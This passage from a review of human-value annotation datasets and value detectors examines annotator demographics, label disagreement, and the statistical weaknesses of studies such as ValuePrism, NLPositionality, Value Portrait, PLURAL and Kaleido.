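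Another useful check would be to show the model one student's examples and have it predict another student's choices. If it predicted them as well as the first student's, the model would have learned how people generally do this task. If it did worse, the students would differ consistently, though perhaps only in how many values each one tends to tick. The paper doesn't report such a check, and with five students and 50 texts, its results could easily change in a larger study.

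### One merged label or every answer

The main argument for merging answers is that it removes careless errors, which would help explain why raters in *Whose Values?* agreed better with the group average than with one another. Many uses, such as a simple test of a value detector, also require a single answer per text. Merging also helps protect annotators' privacy.

A merged label works badly when several answers are right. ValuesML's curators accepted both nature and tradition for the sentence about honey, but a rule allowing only one value would have penalised any model that chose the other. Merging can also favour the most common kind of reader. In *Whose Values?*, raters who held certain values strongly saw those values more often, so an average depends partly on who took part.

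Chew and colleagues recommend handling disagreement according to its cause. If the texts are hard for everyone, the team should clarify them, improve its instructions and merge the answers. If raters differ in stable ways, the team should keep their answers separate, ask them to repeat some judgments, and test models against particular groups of raters or against the spread of answers.

This is sensible advice, but teams can rarely follow it when they publish a corpus, because they don't yet know the cause. They should therefore release every answer, with a code number in place of each worker's identity, because nobody can recover the separate answers from a merged label. They should also include a merged label for those who need one. Researchers need the separate answers to count the ticks that show whether annotators overlook or over-apply a rare value. Where code numbers don't protect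 people well enough, restricting access, as *Whose Values?* does, is better than deleting the answers.

Even when a dataset keeps every answer, a few answers per text give only a rough measure of disagreement. If readers in general are evenly divided over whether an argument appeals to a value, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time, making the argument look clear. ValueEval's first round paid for 15,810 readings, three for each of 5,270 arguments. The same money would have bought 15 readings of each of 1,054 arguments, giving a smaller training set but a much better record of where people disagree.

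## Whose judgments the labels record

If a team releases each worker's answers under a code number, researchers can see, for example, whether worker 12 finds tradition in more texts than worker 30 does. To learn whether older or more religious people generally find it more often, they also need to know the workers' ages and how religious they are. The corpora differ widely in how much they include about the workers.

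| Corpus | Who gave the labels | Where they were | What else the team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, the source of ValueNet's texts | 137 crowd workers, who wrote the rules | 94% had lived in the US for ten years or more | 55% women, 89% white |
| ValueNet | 443 qualified crowd workers | Not reported | Nothing |
| ValueEval | 39 crowd workers, mainly 27 of them | US | Nothing; the team collected no other personal information |
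| ValuePrism | GPT-4, with crowd workers checking a tenth | Not applicable | Eight characteristics, including politics and religion, of a separate group of 613 people |
| *Whose Values?* | 1,079 paid raters | US | Median age 45, 51% women, 61% white, 30% leaning Democrat, 29% leaning Republican; also each rater's own values |
| ValuesML | 66 researchers, assistants and students | Nine language groups | Research experience and value priorities |

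Nobody can connect ValueNet's labels to a particular group of people, or even to a country. Knowing the ages and politics of the workers in ValueEval's second round would be of limited help, because 13 people are too few to represent a country or allow comparisons between groups.

ValuePrism's records describe people who reacted to GPT-4's entries, not people who wrote labels.

### Three cultures behind one label

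A team may call a dataset cross-cultural because its texts come from several cultures, because its annotators do, or because psychologists tested its list of values in many countries. Any one of these can be true without the others.

ValueEval has varied texts, but workers in the US labelled all of them. When a Chinese writer defends long working hours, the label records how people in the US think that writer might answer "Why is that good?" A software engineer in Beijing might well answer differently. With labels only from the US, the collection can't show whether people in China and the US find different values in the same argument.

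In ValuesML, both the texts and the annotators differ between languages, so if the Greek texts received more "tradition" labels than the German ones, the difference could come from the texts or the annotators.

Psychologists have tested Schwartz's value list in dozens of countries, but by asking people about themselves, not by asking them to label texts.

A team could separate the first two influences by taking 200 arguments from the Indian website and 200 from the American crowd workers, then having people in both countries label all 400. If Indian and American annotators labeled the same arguments differently, differences between the texts could not be the cause.

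### What 613 Americans thought of GPT-4's entries

ValuePrism's demographic study is the most direct test of whether one of these datasets suits some groups better than others. Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people (612 according to the appendix) through CloudResearch, which can target participants by demographic group. They tried to reach groups that earlier research had found language models to be biased against. All the participants lived in the US, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

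The participants gave about 31,000 judgments on 683 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had listed for 100 situations. For each entry, they answered "Do you personally agree with this value claim, as related to the action?" They could then write down any perspective missing from the list.

On average, participants agreed with 81% of the entries. That is lower than the 97% in ValuePrism's quality check, which didn't ask workers whether they personally agreed. Everyone agreed that preventing theft can encourage personal responsibility. Only 8% agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord, and only 24% agreed that Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families are pursuing justice.

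The team tested for any difference between the groups in a category, such as the different religions. They also tested for a steady trend where the groups have a natural order, such as age, and otherwise compared the largest group with everyone else. The table gives the p-value for each test, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

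| Category | Agreement: any difference | Agreement: trend, or largest group against the rest | Missing perspective: any difference | Missing perspective: trend, or largest group against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.891 | 0.995 | 0.191 | 0.112 |
| Gender | 0.661 | 0.117 | 0.162 | 0.021 |
| Race | 0.369 | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.428 |
| Politics | 0.897 | 0.322 | 0.889 | 0.316 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.763 | 0.475 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
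| Religion | 0.620 | 0.107 | 0.389 | 0.187 |
| Religiosity | 0.995 | 0.602 | 0.491 | 0.459 |
| Education | 0.194 | 0.718 | 0.132 | 0.972 |

Two of the 32 tests gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. If the tests were independent and no groups differed, two or more such results would appear about 48% of the time. The team therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and neither result came close to the new threshold of 0.0016.

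Sorensen and colleagues interpret this cautiously. They write that they could not reject the hypothesis of no difference, and they call for larger surveys.

### Why this doesn't show that the groups agree

The appendix tables cover only 468 of the participants (412 for race), and some of the groups were very small. The tables include 228 Christians, 98 agnostics and 77 atheists, but only seven Jews, three Hindus and two Muslims, so the test for religion mainly compares Christians with people who have no religion. Only 14 participants were 65 or older.

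The numbers are even smaller for any single entry. The 31,000 judgments are spread over 683 entries, or about 45 per entry, so a group that makes up 10% of the pool contributes four or five to each. Suppose 32 of 40 other participants accept an entry, but only half of a minority group would. If five members of the group answer, Fisher's exact test finds a significant difference only when at most one of them accepts the entry. That happens 19% of the time, so the study would usually miss this large difference.

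After correcting for all 683 entries, the test would never detect the difference, because even if all five people rejected the entry, the p-value would be about 0.001, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00007.

The published tests avoid this problem by averaging each group's answers over all the entries it saw. Each person judged about 50 entries, so the averages for the larger groups are fairly precise. They are also close together, with liberals at 82.6% and conservatives at 80.0%, for example. But averages can hide differences that cancel out. If liberals accepted 90% of one half of the entries and 72% of the other half, and conservatives did the reverse, both groups would average 81%.

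The appendix prints some entries on which liberals and conservatives seem to differ in this way:

| Situation | GPT-4's entry | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing rich people's land to the poor | Efficiency: underused land may be put to better use | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | Duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
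| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | Right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | Personal responsibility: people should earn what they receive | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

These examples don't prove that the groups differ either, because the team picked the largest gaps. A gap like the one for the fugitive would arise by chance about once in 400 comparisons, so we would expect one or two among 683 entries. Still, several of the gaps concern redistribution and self-reliance, where most people would expect liberals and conservatives to disagree.

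To show that two groups agree, a team would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then collect enough answers to rule it out. Ruling out a difference of ten percentage points on a single entry takes about 120 answers from each group, assuming around 80% of both groups accept the entry. With two groups of equal size, the study's 31,000 judgments would have been enough to test about 125 entries this way.

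### Volunteers from 87 countries

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. They asked new people to judge how acceptable the actions in 300 Social Chemistry items are. The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves, in this case how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them.

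For this task, 612 volunteers gave 11,294 ratings. This task and a second one on hate speech together drew people from 87 countries. The team deliberately chose items that people were likely to disagree about, so the results probably overstate how much people disagree about ordinary items.

Some of the printed examples show large gaps between groups. Women rated "telling a woman what to do" at −1.33 on average, where negative scores mean "bad", while men rated it at −0.38. Christians rated "going to church to practice your religion" at 1.33, and people with no religion rated it at 0.05. But as with ValuePrism's examples, the team selected these to illustrate disagreement, and some of the groups had few raters per item.

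In their main analysis, Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each item and correlated the averages with Social Chemistry's original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for people from African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 for people from Latin America. They conclude that the dataset aligns most closely with young, white, educated people from English-speaking countries.

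Group size could explain much of this pattern. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per item, while people from Latin America gave about one. Individual ratings are noisy and averaging reduces that noise, so a small group's ratings will correlate less with the labels even if its members think like everyone else.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Krippendorff's alpha within the English-speaking group was 0.51, which means that about half the variation in one person's ratings reflects a view shared with the rest of the group. For an average of *k* ratings, the shared part rises to

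*k* × 0.51 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.51),

or 0.97 for 28 ratings. Correlations shrink with the square root of the shared part. If the English-speaking group had given only one rating per item, its correlation with the labels would have been about

0.76 × √(0.51 / 0.97) = 0.55.

The same calculation gives an expected figure for other groups, assuming they share the English-speaking group's views and their ratings are spread evenly across the items.

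| Where participants had lived longest | Ratings per item | Reported correlation | Expected from group size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 28 | 0.76 | – |
| Protestant Europe | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "Confucian" countries | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| African and Islamic countries | 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Latin America | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The figures for Protestant Europe and for African and Islamic countries are about what English-speaking participants would have produced in groups of the same size. People from the countries that the study calls Confucian matched the labels better than expected. Only the Latin American figure is clearly lower than expected, and with so few ratings the difference could be due to chance. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the dataset favours particular cultures. The team could check by drawing random samples of English-speaking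 participants, each as small as one of the other groups, and recalculating the correlations.

Santy and colleagues also suggest that datasets tend to agree with people who resemble their original annotators. Social Chemistry's workers were mostly women between 30 and 39. But women's ratings correlated with the labels only slightly better than men's (0.74 against 0.73), and ratings from people aged 30 to 40 correlated less well (0.66) than those from people aged 20 to 30 (0.74). The younger group gave nearly five times as many ratings, which again could explain its higher correlation.

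Even a solid result here would apply only indirectly to ValueNet, whose annotators answered a different question about Social Chemistry's situations. *Whose Values?* provides better evidence that background matters for value labels, since it found that ratings varied with the raters' politics and their own values.

### Tagging texts by who agrees with them

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured people's own values with a questionnaire, asked the same people whether they agreed with various texts, and looked for texts that appealed mainly to people with a particular value. They avoided asking annotators which values they see in a text, arguing that labels made that way carry the annotators' biases and stereotypes about values.

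1. The team collected 104 questions from conversations with chatbots, from r/AmItheAsshole and from Dear Abby.
2. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each question, making 520 pairs of question and response.
3. About 46 people rated each response on a six-point scale, answering "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" The whole study had 681 participants (by coincidence, as many as took part in ValueNet).
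4. Participants then filled in a 21-item questionnaire that measures how much they care about each of Schwartz's ten values. It came last so that it wouldn't influence the ratings.
5. For each response and each value, the team correlated people's ratings with their questionnaire scores. To measure a value, it kept the responses with a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.3.

Suppose somebody asks whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings, and one response recommends telling the truth gently. If people who care a lot about benevolence tend to agree with that response, and people who care less tend to disagree, the response becomes a benevolence item, even if none of them notices that benevolence is involved.

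This removes the annotator's interpretation of the value, but it introduces other problems. The team tested 520 responses against ten values, which makes 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 about 4.3% of the time, so about 220 correlations would pass that threshold even if no response were related to any value. The team found 549, so some of them clearly reflect real connections, but as many as two in five could be due to chance.

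Han and colleagues chose 46 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. By the usual formula, that would take about 85 people, and 46 are roughly enough to detect a correlation of 0.4. They therefore probably missed many real correlations and accepted some false ones.

The evidence that the items work is also weaker than it could be. The team supports their validity with the same correlations, of at least 0.3, that it used to select them. Testing the items on new raters would be fairer, since those that passed by chance would mostly fail the second time. The team also reports a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistent the items for the same value are) between 0.76 and 0.96. But it calculated this from language models' answers, which doesn't show that the items would be as consistent for people.

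A correlation can also come from something other than the value, such as age. In the European survey data the team uses elsewhere in the paper, older people care more about tradition, conformity and security. If older raters liked a response for an unrelated reason, it could be labeled as a tradition item. The participants took the survey in English, and the team acknowledges that the group had limited ethnic diversity. Some of the tags might change with a different population.

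### Did ValueNet's labels fail the test?

Han and colleagues also tried their method on a sample of ValueNet's scenarios. Only 5% matched their original label, and the team concludes that the rest "likely reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes". For Value FULCRA, 10% matched.

That conclusion goes too far, because the two methods measure different things. A ValueNet worker who labels "I miss mom" +1 for benevolence is judging how the scenario relates to the value. Value Portrait tests whether people who care more about benevolence are also more likely to identify with missing their mother. If nearly everybody misses their mother, there will be no correlation, but the original label can still be sensible.

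The test is also very hard to pass. Before settling on its final procedure, the team asked GPT-4o to write responses that each expressed a particular value, and only 11.25% matched the intended value. The 5% result looks much less damning by comparison, but it is still a good reason not to use ValueNet's scenarios as a personality test. Agreement with a scenario labelled +1 for benevolence is weak evidence of how much a person or model cares about benevolence.

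### Survey answers turned into training data

Value Portrait still needs dozens of people to rate every text. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) avoid this by turning some of the answers from an existing survey into examples for training language models. The Integrated Values Survey, which they used, holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, drawn from nationally representative samples.

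It first sorted related survey questions into 59 groups. It kept the 41 groups about what people ought to do or want, such as which qualities children should learn. It dropped questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services.

The team drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education. For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model used the person's demographic profile and answers to write five training items. Each item contains a question a user might ask, a response that fits the person's answers and a response that doesn't. For example, if a respondent puts family far ahead of work, the question might be about a promotion in another city, and the preferred response might advise staying near one's parents. The model then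 expanded the responses to sound more like a chatbot's.

These numbers multiply to 410,000 items, somewhat fewer than the roughly 500,000 that the paper reports. All of them are in English.

The survey respondents gave their own answers but never saw the items. Each "preference" is a language model's guess about what someone with those answers would prefer. Such guesses can exaggerate differences between groups. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a man or as a woman, the male persona scored 0.51 points higher on conformity, while the difference between real men and women was 0.02. PLURAL used other models and gave them real survey answers, which should limit the exaggeration, but the demographic profile could still lead to stereotyping.

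Agarwal and colleagues tested the dataset in three ways.

**The generated items can usually be traced to the right country.** For 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a simple program predicted the country with 89.4% accuracy from the original survey answers and 78.0% from the generated items. Random guessing would give 20%. Some of the 78.0% may come from details unrelated to values. If the profiles named the country, the items could mention local foods or festivals, which the program could use to identify it. The items also preserved the variety among respondents within each country fairly well.

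To test whether training on the items moves a model towards a country's values, the team trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the five countries. They compared the models with GLOBE, a study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how far people accept unequal power. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers. Training reduced the average distance from the country's GLOBE scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the model where the user was from, without training it, reduced the distance by at most 6.3%.

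Another comparison suggests that the survey answers help. For India, training a model on items based on the survey reduced the distance by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the same number of items written from invented personas.

However, the five trained models differed much less than the five countries do. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE scores, or 30% with a different training method. Much of the improvement may therefore come from one shift that brings the model closer to all five countries. Comparing the Indian model with Japan's scores would help to test this. If it came as close to Japan as the Japanese model does, the training would have taught it little that is specific to India. In addition, GLOBE's scores come from surveys of middle managers, who may not share the values of the rest of their country.

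The team showed 176 evaluators pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was more typical of values commonly held in their country.

| Chance that evaluators preferred the PLURAL-trained model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the original model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Over a model trained on Community Alignment, an earlier dataset of people's preferences | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.57 |

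The Brazilian results and the overall result in the second row were not statistically significant. The team used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the difference between the models would probably be harder to notice in ordinary conversation. The evaluators were mostly young and male, but this matters less than usual because they were judging what is typical of their country, not giving their own views.

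PLURAL also keeps answers that many people would object to. If a respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, the preferred response defends that position. Removing such answers would have made the data a less accurate record of what people think. Agarwal and colleagues kept them on purpose and leave it to others to decide which values a model should learn.

None of the three tests checks whether the items match the preferences of the people whose survey answers were used to generate them. The original respondents are anonymous, but the team could recruit a few hundred new people, give them the same survey questions, generate items from their answers and ask them which response they prefer.

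## What models trained on these labels learn

A value detector's score depends on the labels as much as on the model, because a detector that interprets a text well still loses points when the text is labeled incorrectly.

### ValueNet's detector

Qiu and colleagues trained their detectors in 2021. Each input consists of an opening marker, a marker for one of Schwartz's ten values, and the scenario. The model returns a number between −1 and 1 for that value, so a full profile of a scenario takes ten inputs, one per value.

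Most of the models were trained to minimise mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. This favours predictions between the possible labels when the correct one is uncertain. If a scenario seems equally likely to be labelled +1 or −1, predicting 0 gives an expected error of 1, while predicting either extreme gives 2. Because 0 is also the code for "unrelated", a score near 0 can mean either that the value isn't involved or that it is involved but the model can't predict whether the label is +1 or −1.

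To measure accuracy, the team rounded the predictions to the nearest whole number. BERT was right 61% of the time.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (harms the value) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| +1 (promotes the value) | 0.71 | 0.39 |

This table shows the hedging. BERT found only 39% of the scenarios that promote a value, and fewer than half of its "unrelated" predictions were right.

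BERT's 61% accuracy on this three-label task is also only modestly above what simpler methods achieve. The models' recalls and accuracies imply that about half of the test labels are −1, roughly 28% are 0 and 22% are +1, so always answering −1 would be right about 50% of the time. FastText, a much simpler classifier based on word vectors, reached 58%. BERT does better on squared error, at 0.39, compared with about 0.64 for always predicting the average label. Its unrounded scores therefore carry more information than its accuracy suggests.

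The team trained BART, a language model, to choose among three classes instead of predicting a number, and it had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its published recalls are 0 for −1, 0.83 for 0 and 0.49 for +1, but with the label shares above, those would give an accuracy of only about 34%. The software probably numbered the three classes 0, 1 and 2, and the table then listed each recall one label too high. The 0.83 would then belong to −1 and the 0.49 to 0 ("unrelated"), and an accuracy of 67% would imply a recall of about 0.54 for +1. If so, the published accuracy is correct, and BART does detect harm to values.

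Accuracy also varies between values. BERT was right 60% of the time on tradition but only 35% on power, hardly better than picking one of the three answers at random. The balanced version of the dataset raised accuracy on power to 41%, and the augmented version lowered it to 33%.

### From scores to a chatbot's reward

Qiu and colleagues then used the detector to train chatbots on PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations in which each speaker has a short profile with sentences such as "I like to ski" and "I have four children". The chatbot earns a reward when its replies match the profile's values:

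1. The detector gives ten scores to each profile sentence and each reply.
2. For each reply, the program multiplies its ten scores by those of a profile sentence and adds up the products. It scales the result to lie between −1 and 1, and keeps the profile sentence with the highest result.
3. Each profile sentence has a counter that starts at 1 and goes up by one for every reply matched to it.
4. The program raises each positive match to the power of its sentence's counter and adds up the results.

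The counter lowers the reward for repetition. Suppose two replies each have a match of 0.8. If both match the sentence about skiing, its counter reaches 3, and the total reward is 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02. If they match different sentences, each counter reaches 2, and the total is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28.

When a reply's match score is negative, the published formula penalizes a slight mismatch far more than a complete contradiction of the profile. The exponent becomes negative, so with a counter of 2, a score of −0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1⁻² = 100 points, while a score of −1 gives a penalty of only 1. The team's code may differ from the formula, and negative scores may be rare, since a reply gets one only if it clashes with every profile sentence.

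A bigger concern is that the reward relies on untested scores. ValueNet's workers labelled each scenario for only one value, but the reward uses scores for all ten values on every sentence. These include many sentence-value pairs that the keyword search would never have selected, and the 61% accuracy doesn't cover those pairs.

Training that also used the reward did slightly better than ordinary training, as the table shows. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the real next reply, so lower is better. F1 here measures word overlap between the generated reply and the real one.

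| Chatbot and profiles | Real reply ranked first | Perplexity | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original profiles | 14.5% → 16.4% | 17.23 → 16.83 | 18.74 → 18.76 |
| GPT-2, reworded profiles | 10.3% → 12.2% | 20.64 → 19.98 | 18.29 → 17.88 |
| DialoGPT, original profiles | 20.2% → 21.0% | 14.38 → 13.84 | 20.16 → 20.22 |
| DialoGPT, reworded profiles | 15.8% → 18.8% | 17.35 → 17.01 | 19.08 → 19.79 |

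Qiu and colleagues report a significant improvement on every metric, but the result was worse in one of the twelve comparisons. They also claim the best results to date on perplexity and word overlap, but on the original profiles, DialoGPT had already beaten the previous best system (perplexity 15.12, word overlap 19.77) without any reward for values.

The comparison also lacks a chatbot rewarded for making its replies similar to its profile without using values, so it is hard to tell whether the values helped or whether any reward for staying close to the profile would have worked as well.

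The detector's scores were somewhat more useful for recognising emotions. When the team added them to BERT's input for a task with 32 emotions, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 45.7%.

### Unfamiliar arguments

The argument collection allows a harder test, because it includes texts unlike anything in the training data. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report macro F1 over the 20 value categories for several models from around the time of the 2023 competition.

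| Model | Main test set (1,576 arguments) | Nahj al-Balagha (279) | The New York Times (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every category | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained on this task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on the arguments | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Competition winner, 12 models combined | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The winner's score fell by 0.22 on the medieval Islamic text and by 0.31 on the newspaper editorials. At least two other things changed along with the texts, so these drops aren't enough to conclude that the models learned only how Americans argue online.

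One reason F1 is lower on the other texts is that true labels are rarer there. They make up 15% of all argument-category pairs in the main test set, 7% in the Nahj al-Balagha and 8% in the editorials. F1 falls when true labels are rarer, even if the model's error rates don't change. On the main test set, the winner found 62% of the true labels, and 51% of its positive predictions were right, so it wrongly assigned a category to about 10.5% of the pairs that lacked it. If the 62% and 10.5% rates had held on the other texts, F1 would have dropped to about 0.41 for the Nahj al-Balagha and 0.44 for the editorials. Rarity would then account for around two thirds of the fall on the Nahj al-Balagha and two fifths of the fall on the editorials. The estimate is rough because it treats averages over 20 categories as if they described a single one.

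The other change is that an expert reviewed the labels for these two sources. The winner still found 62% of the true labels in the Nahj al-Balagha and 57% in the editorials, so it didn't miss many more values. Its errors were mostly false positives, and only 23% and 16% of its positive predictions were right. An expert with a stricter standard for what counts as an appeal to a value would produce the same pattern. Twelve of the 80 editorial arguments have no value label, so every category a model finds in them counts as an error. Scoring the models against MACE's original labels would show how much the expert's review contributed.

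The editorial scores are also very uncertain. There are 80 arguments, and 8% of the argument-category pairs are labeled positive, so a category has about six positive examples on average, and one mistake can change its F1 considerably.

Accuracy would be misleading here. The winner was right on 79% of pairs in the editorials, but answering "no" every time would have been right on 92%.

The winner scored 0.71 on the main validation set and 0.56 on the test set. The trained Llama model scored about the same on both (0.51 and 0.53), so the validation arguments probably weren't easier. The winning team may have used them to build its system.

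The trained Llama model's macro F1 on the 54 individual values was 0.38. The published agreement levels imply an F1 of about 0.45 to 0.53 between two workers, so the model matched the merged labels less well than workers matched each other. However, macro F1 gives rare values more weight than the workers' figure does.

Researchers still use these datasets to test newer methods. *EAVIT* (2025) trains a larger Llama-2 model (13 billion parameters) to detect values, and tests it on both versions of the argument collection and on the augmented version of ValueNet, which labels some disputed scenarios "unrelated". A model that correctly detects the disputed value in one of these scenarios is marked wrong, so a higher score on augmented ValueNet may partly reflect that the model has learned this relabeling.

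### News sentences and the choice of cut-off

Yeste and Rosso studied which design choices help when only a single consumer graphics card is available. They used the expert-labelled sentences from news and manifestos in English, about 86% of them machine-translated. Their main model was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT.

| System | Macro F1 over 19 values |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, cut-off 0.5 | 0.282 |
| DeBERTa, tuned cut-off (about 0.3) | 0.315 |
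| DeBERTa with a first stage that removes sentences without values | 0.302 |
| Three DeBERTa models combined | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B with 20 examples and a first stage | 0.238 |
| Two versions of Gemma 2 9B combined | 0.277 |

Lowering the cut-off for assigning a label was the easiest change and helped most. A detector gives each value a probability, and by default a program assigns the label when the probability exceeds 0.5. For rare values, the probability seldom gets that high. Suppose ten sentences each have a 40% chance of expressing humility, and four of them do. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program labels none of them and its F1 is 0. With a cut-off of 0.3, it labels all ten, finds all four true cases and reaches an F1 of 0.57.

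Yeste and Rosso chose the cut-off on separate validation data, and it improved F1 in all three training runs. It also raised the F1 of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, from 0.267 to 0.309. Adding word lists, topics or the two preceding sentences raised F1 by at most 0.005, which they could not distinguish from chance differences between runs. The best competition entry for English had scored about 0.28. Teams that compared elaborate systems at the default cut-off may therefore have credited their designs with gains that a better cut-off would also have produced.

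The first stage, which predicts whether a sentence expresses any value, reached an F1 of about 0.73. Yeste and Rosso conclude that models can reliably learn this from single sentences. But 51% of the test sentences express a value, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.67. The first stage does only moderately better, and the second stage can't label sentences that the first wrongly removes, which helps explain why adding the first stage didn't improve the full system.

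The detectors did best on nature and tradition, which have distinctive vocabularies. Many errors came from confusing related values, such as benevolence with universalism, or societal security with conformity to rules. Yeste and Rosso suggest scoring systems by how far apart the predicted and true values lie on Schwartz's circle, so that closer predictions are penalized less. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) builds on this work by using Schwartz's higher-order groups as a first stage.

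Yeste and Rosso tested four general-purpose language models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the instructions. Ministral 8B's score on the validation data ranged from 0.087 to 0.177 depending on how the question was phrased. Adding short definitions of the values helped three of the four models. The study didn't test much larger commercial models, so its finding that specialised detectors outperform general-purpose models may not hold for them.

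### Kaleido against GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido on the labels that GPT-4 wrote for ValuePrism, then tested whether it outperformed GPT-4. Kaleido is based on Flan-T5 and comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. For each new situation, it generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, then drops those it rates as irrelevant and those that are too similar to another candidate.

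Two raters compared Kaleido's list with GPT-4's for each of 200 situations. The percentages show how often they preferred Kaleido's.

| Version of Kaleido | Entries per list | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, short lists | 5.0 | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| 3 billion, standard | 8.2 | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| 3 billion, long lists | 11.1 | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% |
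| 3 billion, without the relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| 11 billion, standard | 8.3 | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |

GPT-4's lists had seven entries on average. The preference for Kaleido is real but modest. With 400 judgments per version, chance can shift a percentage by about five points either way, so the standard 3-billion-parameter version may be only slightly better than GPT-4.

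The accuracy ratings suggest that raters favored longer lists. Longer lists cover more but also give a model more chances to include something wrong, yet raters judged them more accurate than the standard lists from the same model. They also rated Kaleido's lists as more accurate after the team removed the filter meant to exclude irrelevant entries. The fairer test of the filter compares the two versions with about 11 entries, where filtering raised overall preference from 51.9% to 58.0%.

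Raters also judged single entries, approving 94.8% of the largest Kaleido model's explanations and 92.6% of its valences, compared with 94.7% and 93.1% for GPT-4. A small, openly available model can therefore produce entries that people find about as plausible as GPT-4's. But raters only judged entries they were shown, so these results don't show that Kaleido predicts which values people would raise themselves. Its relevance scores correlated only weakly with people's judgments.

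Kaleido's training carried over to some other moral tasks. On ETHICS, a set of moral questions written by crowd workers, Kaleido averaged 43.7% without training on the questions, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 40.6% with a few examples. Kaleido was much better than ChatGPT at judging which of two situations is more pleasant (76.5% against 59.4%) but worse at everyday moral judgments (71.5% against 80.3%).

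### Telling the model which perspective to predict

Kaleido gives separate answers for separate values. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, apply a similar idea to any task where people's values might lead them to different answers. They sort the labels into groups that share a value perspective and train one model to make a separate prediction for each group. The model learns a vector for each group and adds it to its representation of the text. Training also penalizes the model if its average prediction for a group differs from that group's labels.

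In one test, they had GPT-4o-mini assign each ValuePrism entry to one or more of Schwartz's ten values, then trained their model to predict whether the entry supports or opposes the action. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their model reached 0.89, compared with 0.72 for a model trained only on the majority label for each situation.

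They also checked calibration, meaning whether events that a model gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A slope of 1 means that the true rate rises by ten points whenever the predicted probability does. For the majority model the slope averaged 0.42, so a ten-point rise in predicted probability went with only about a four-point rise in the true rate. For the new model the slope was 0.98.

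These results are weaker evidence against merging labels than they seem, because the comparison is uneven. GPT-4 wrote all of ValuePrism's labels, so the apparent disagreement about a situation is one model's list of considerations on both sides. Taking the majority of such a list makes little sense, because opposing entries can both be right. For example, GPT-4 can mark honesty as opposing a lie and a friend's well-being as supporting it without contradicting itself.

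The new model also receives the value group as input, and the majority model doesn't. Predicting "opposes" for a lie is much easier if the input includes honesty. GPT-4o-mini also had access to whether each entry supported or opposed the action when it chose the group, so the group may reveal part of the answer. Two other methods that use the groups scored 0.84 and 0.87, so the new design improves on them by 0.02 to 0.05.

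The test on DICES, a set of 990 chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, is more informative about human disagreement. Sixty people rated each conversation, and Parappan and Henao grouped the ratings by the raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. Their model reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the majority model and 0.70 for a method that learned a separate output for each rater. This result supports keeping raters' answers separate, but because the groups are demographic, it doesn't show that raters' values explain the differences.

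### Why a detector can't choose an action

Sorensen and colleagues tried using Kaleido, a model that scores actions on values, to decide which actions are acceptable. Their program multiplies each entry's relevance by its valence, adds up the results, and counts the action as acceptable if the total is positive.

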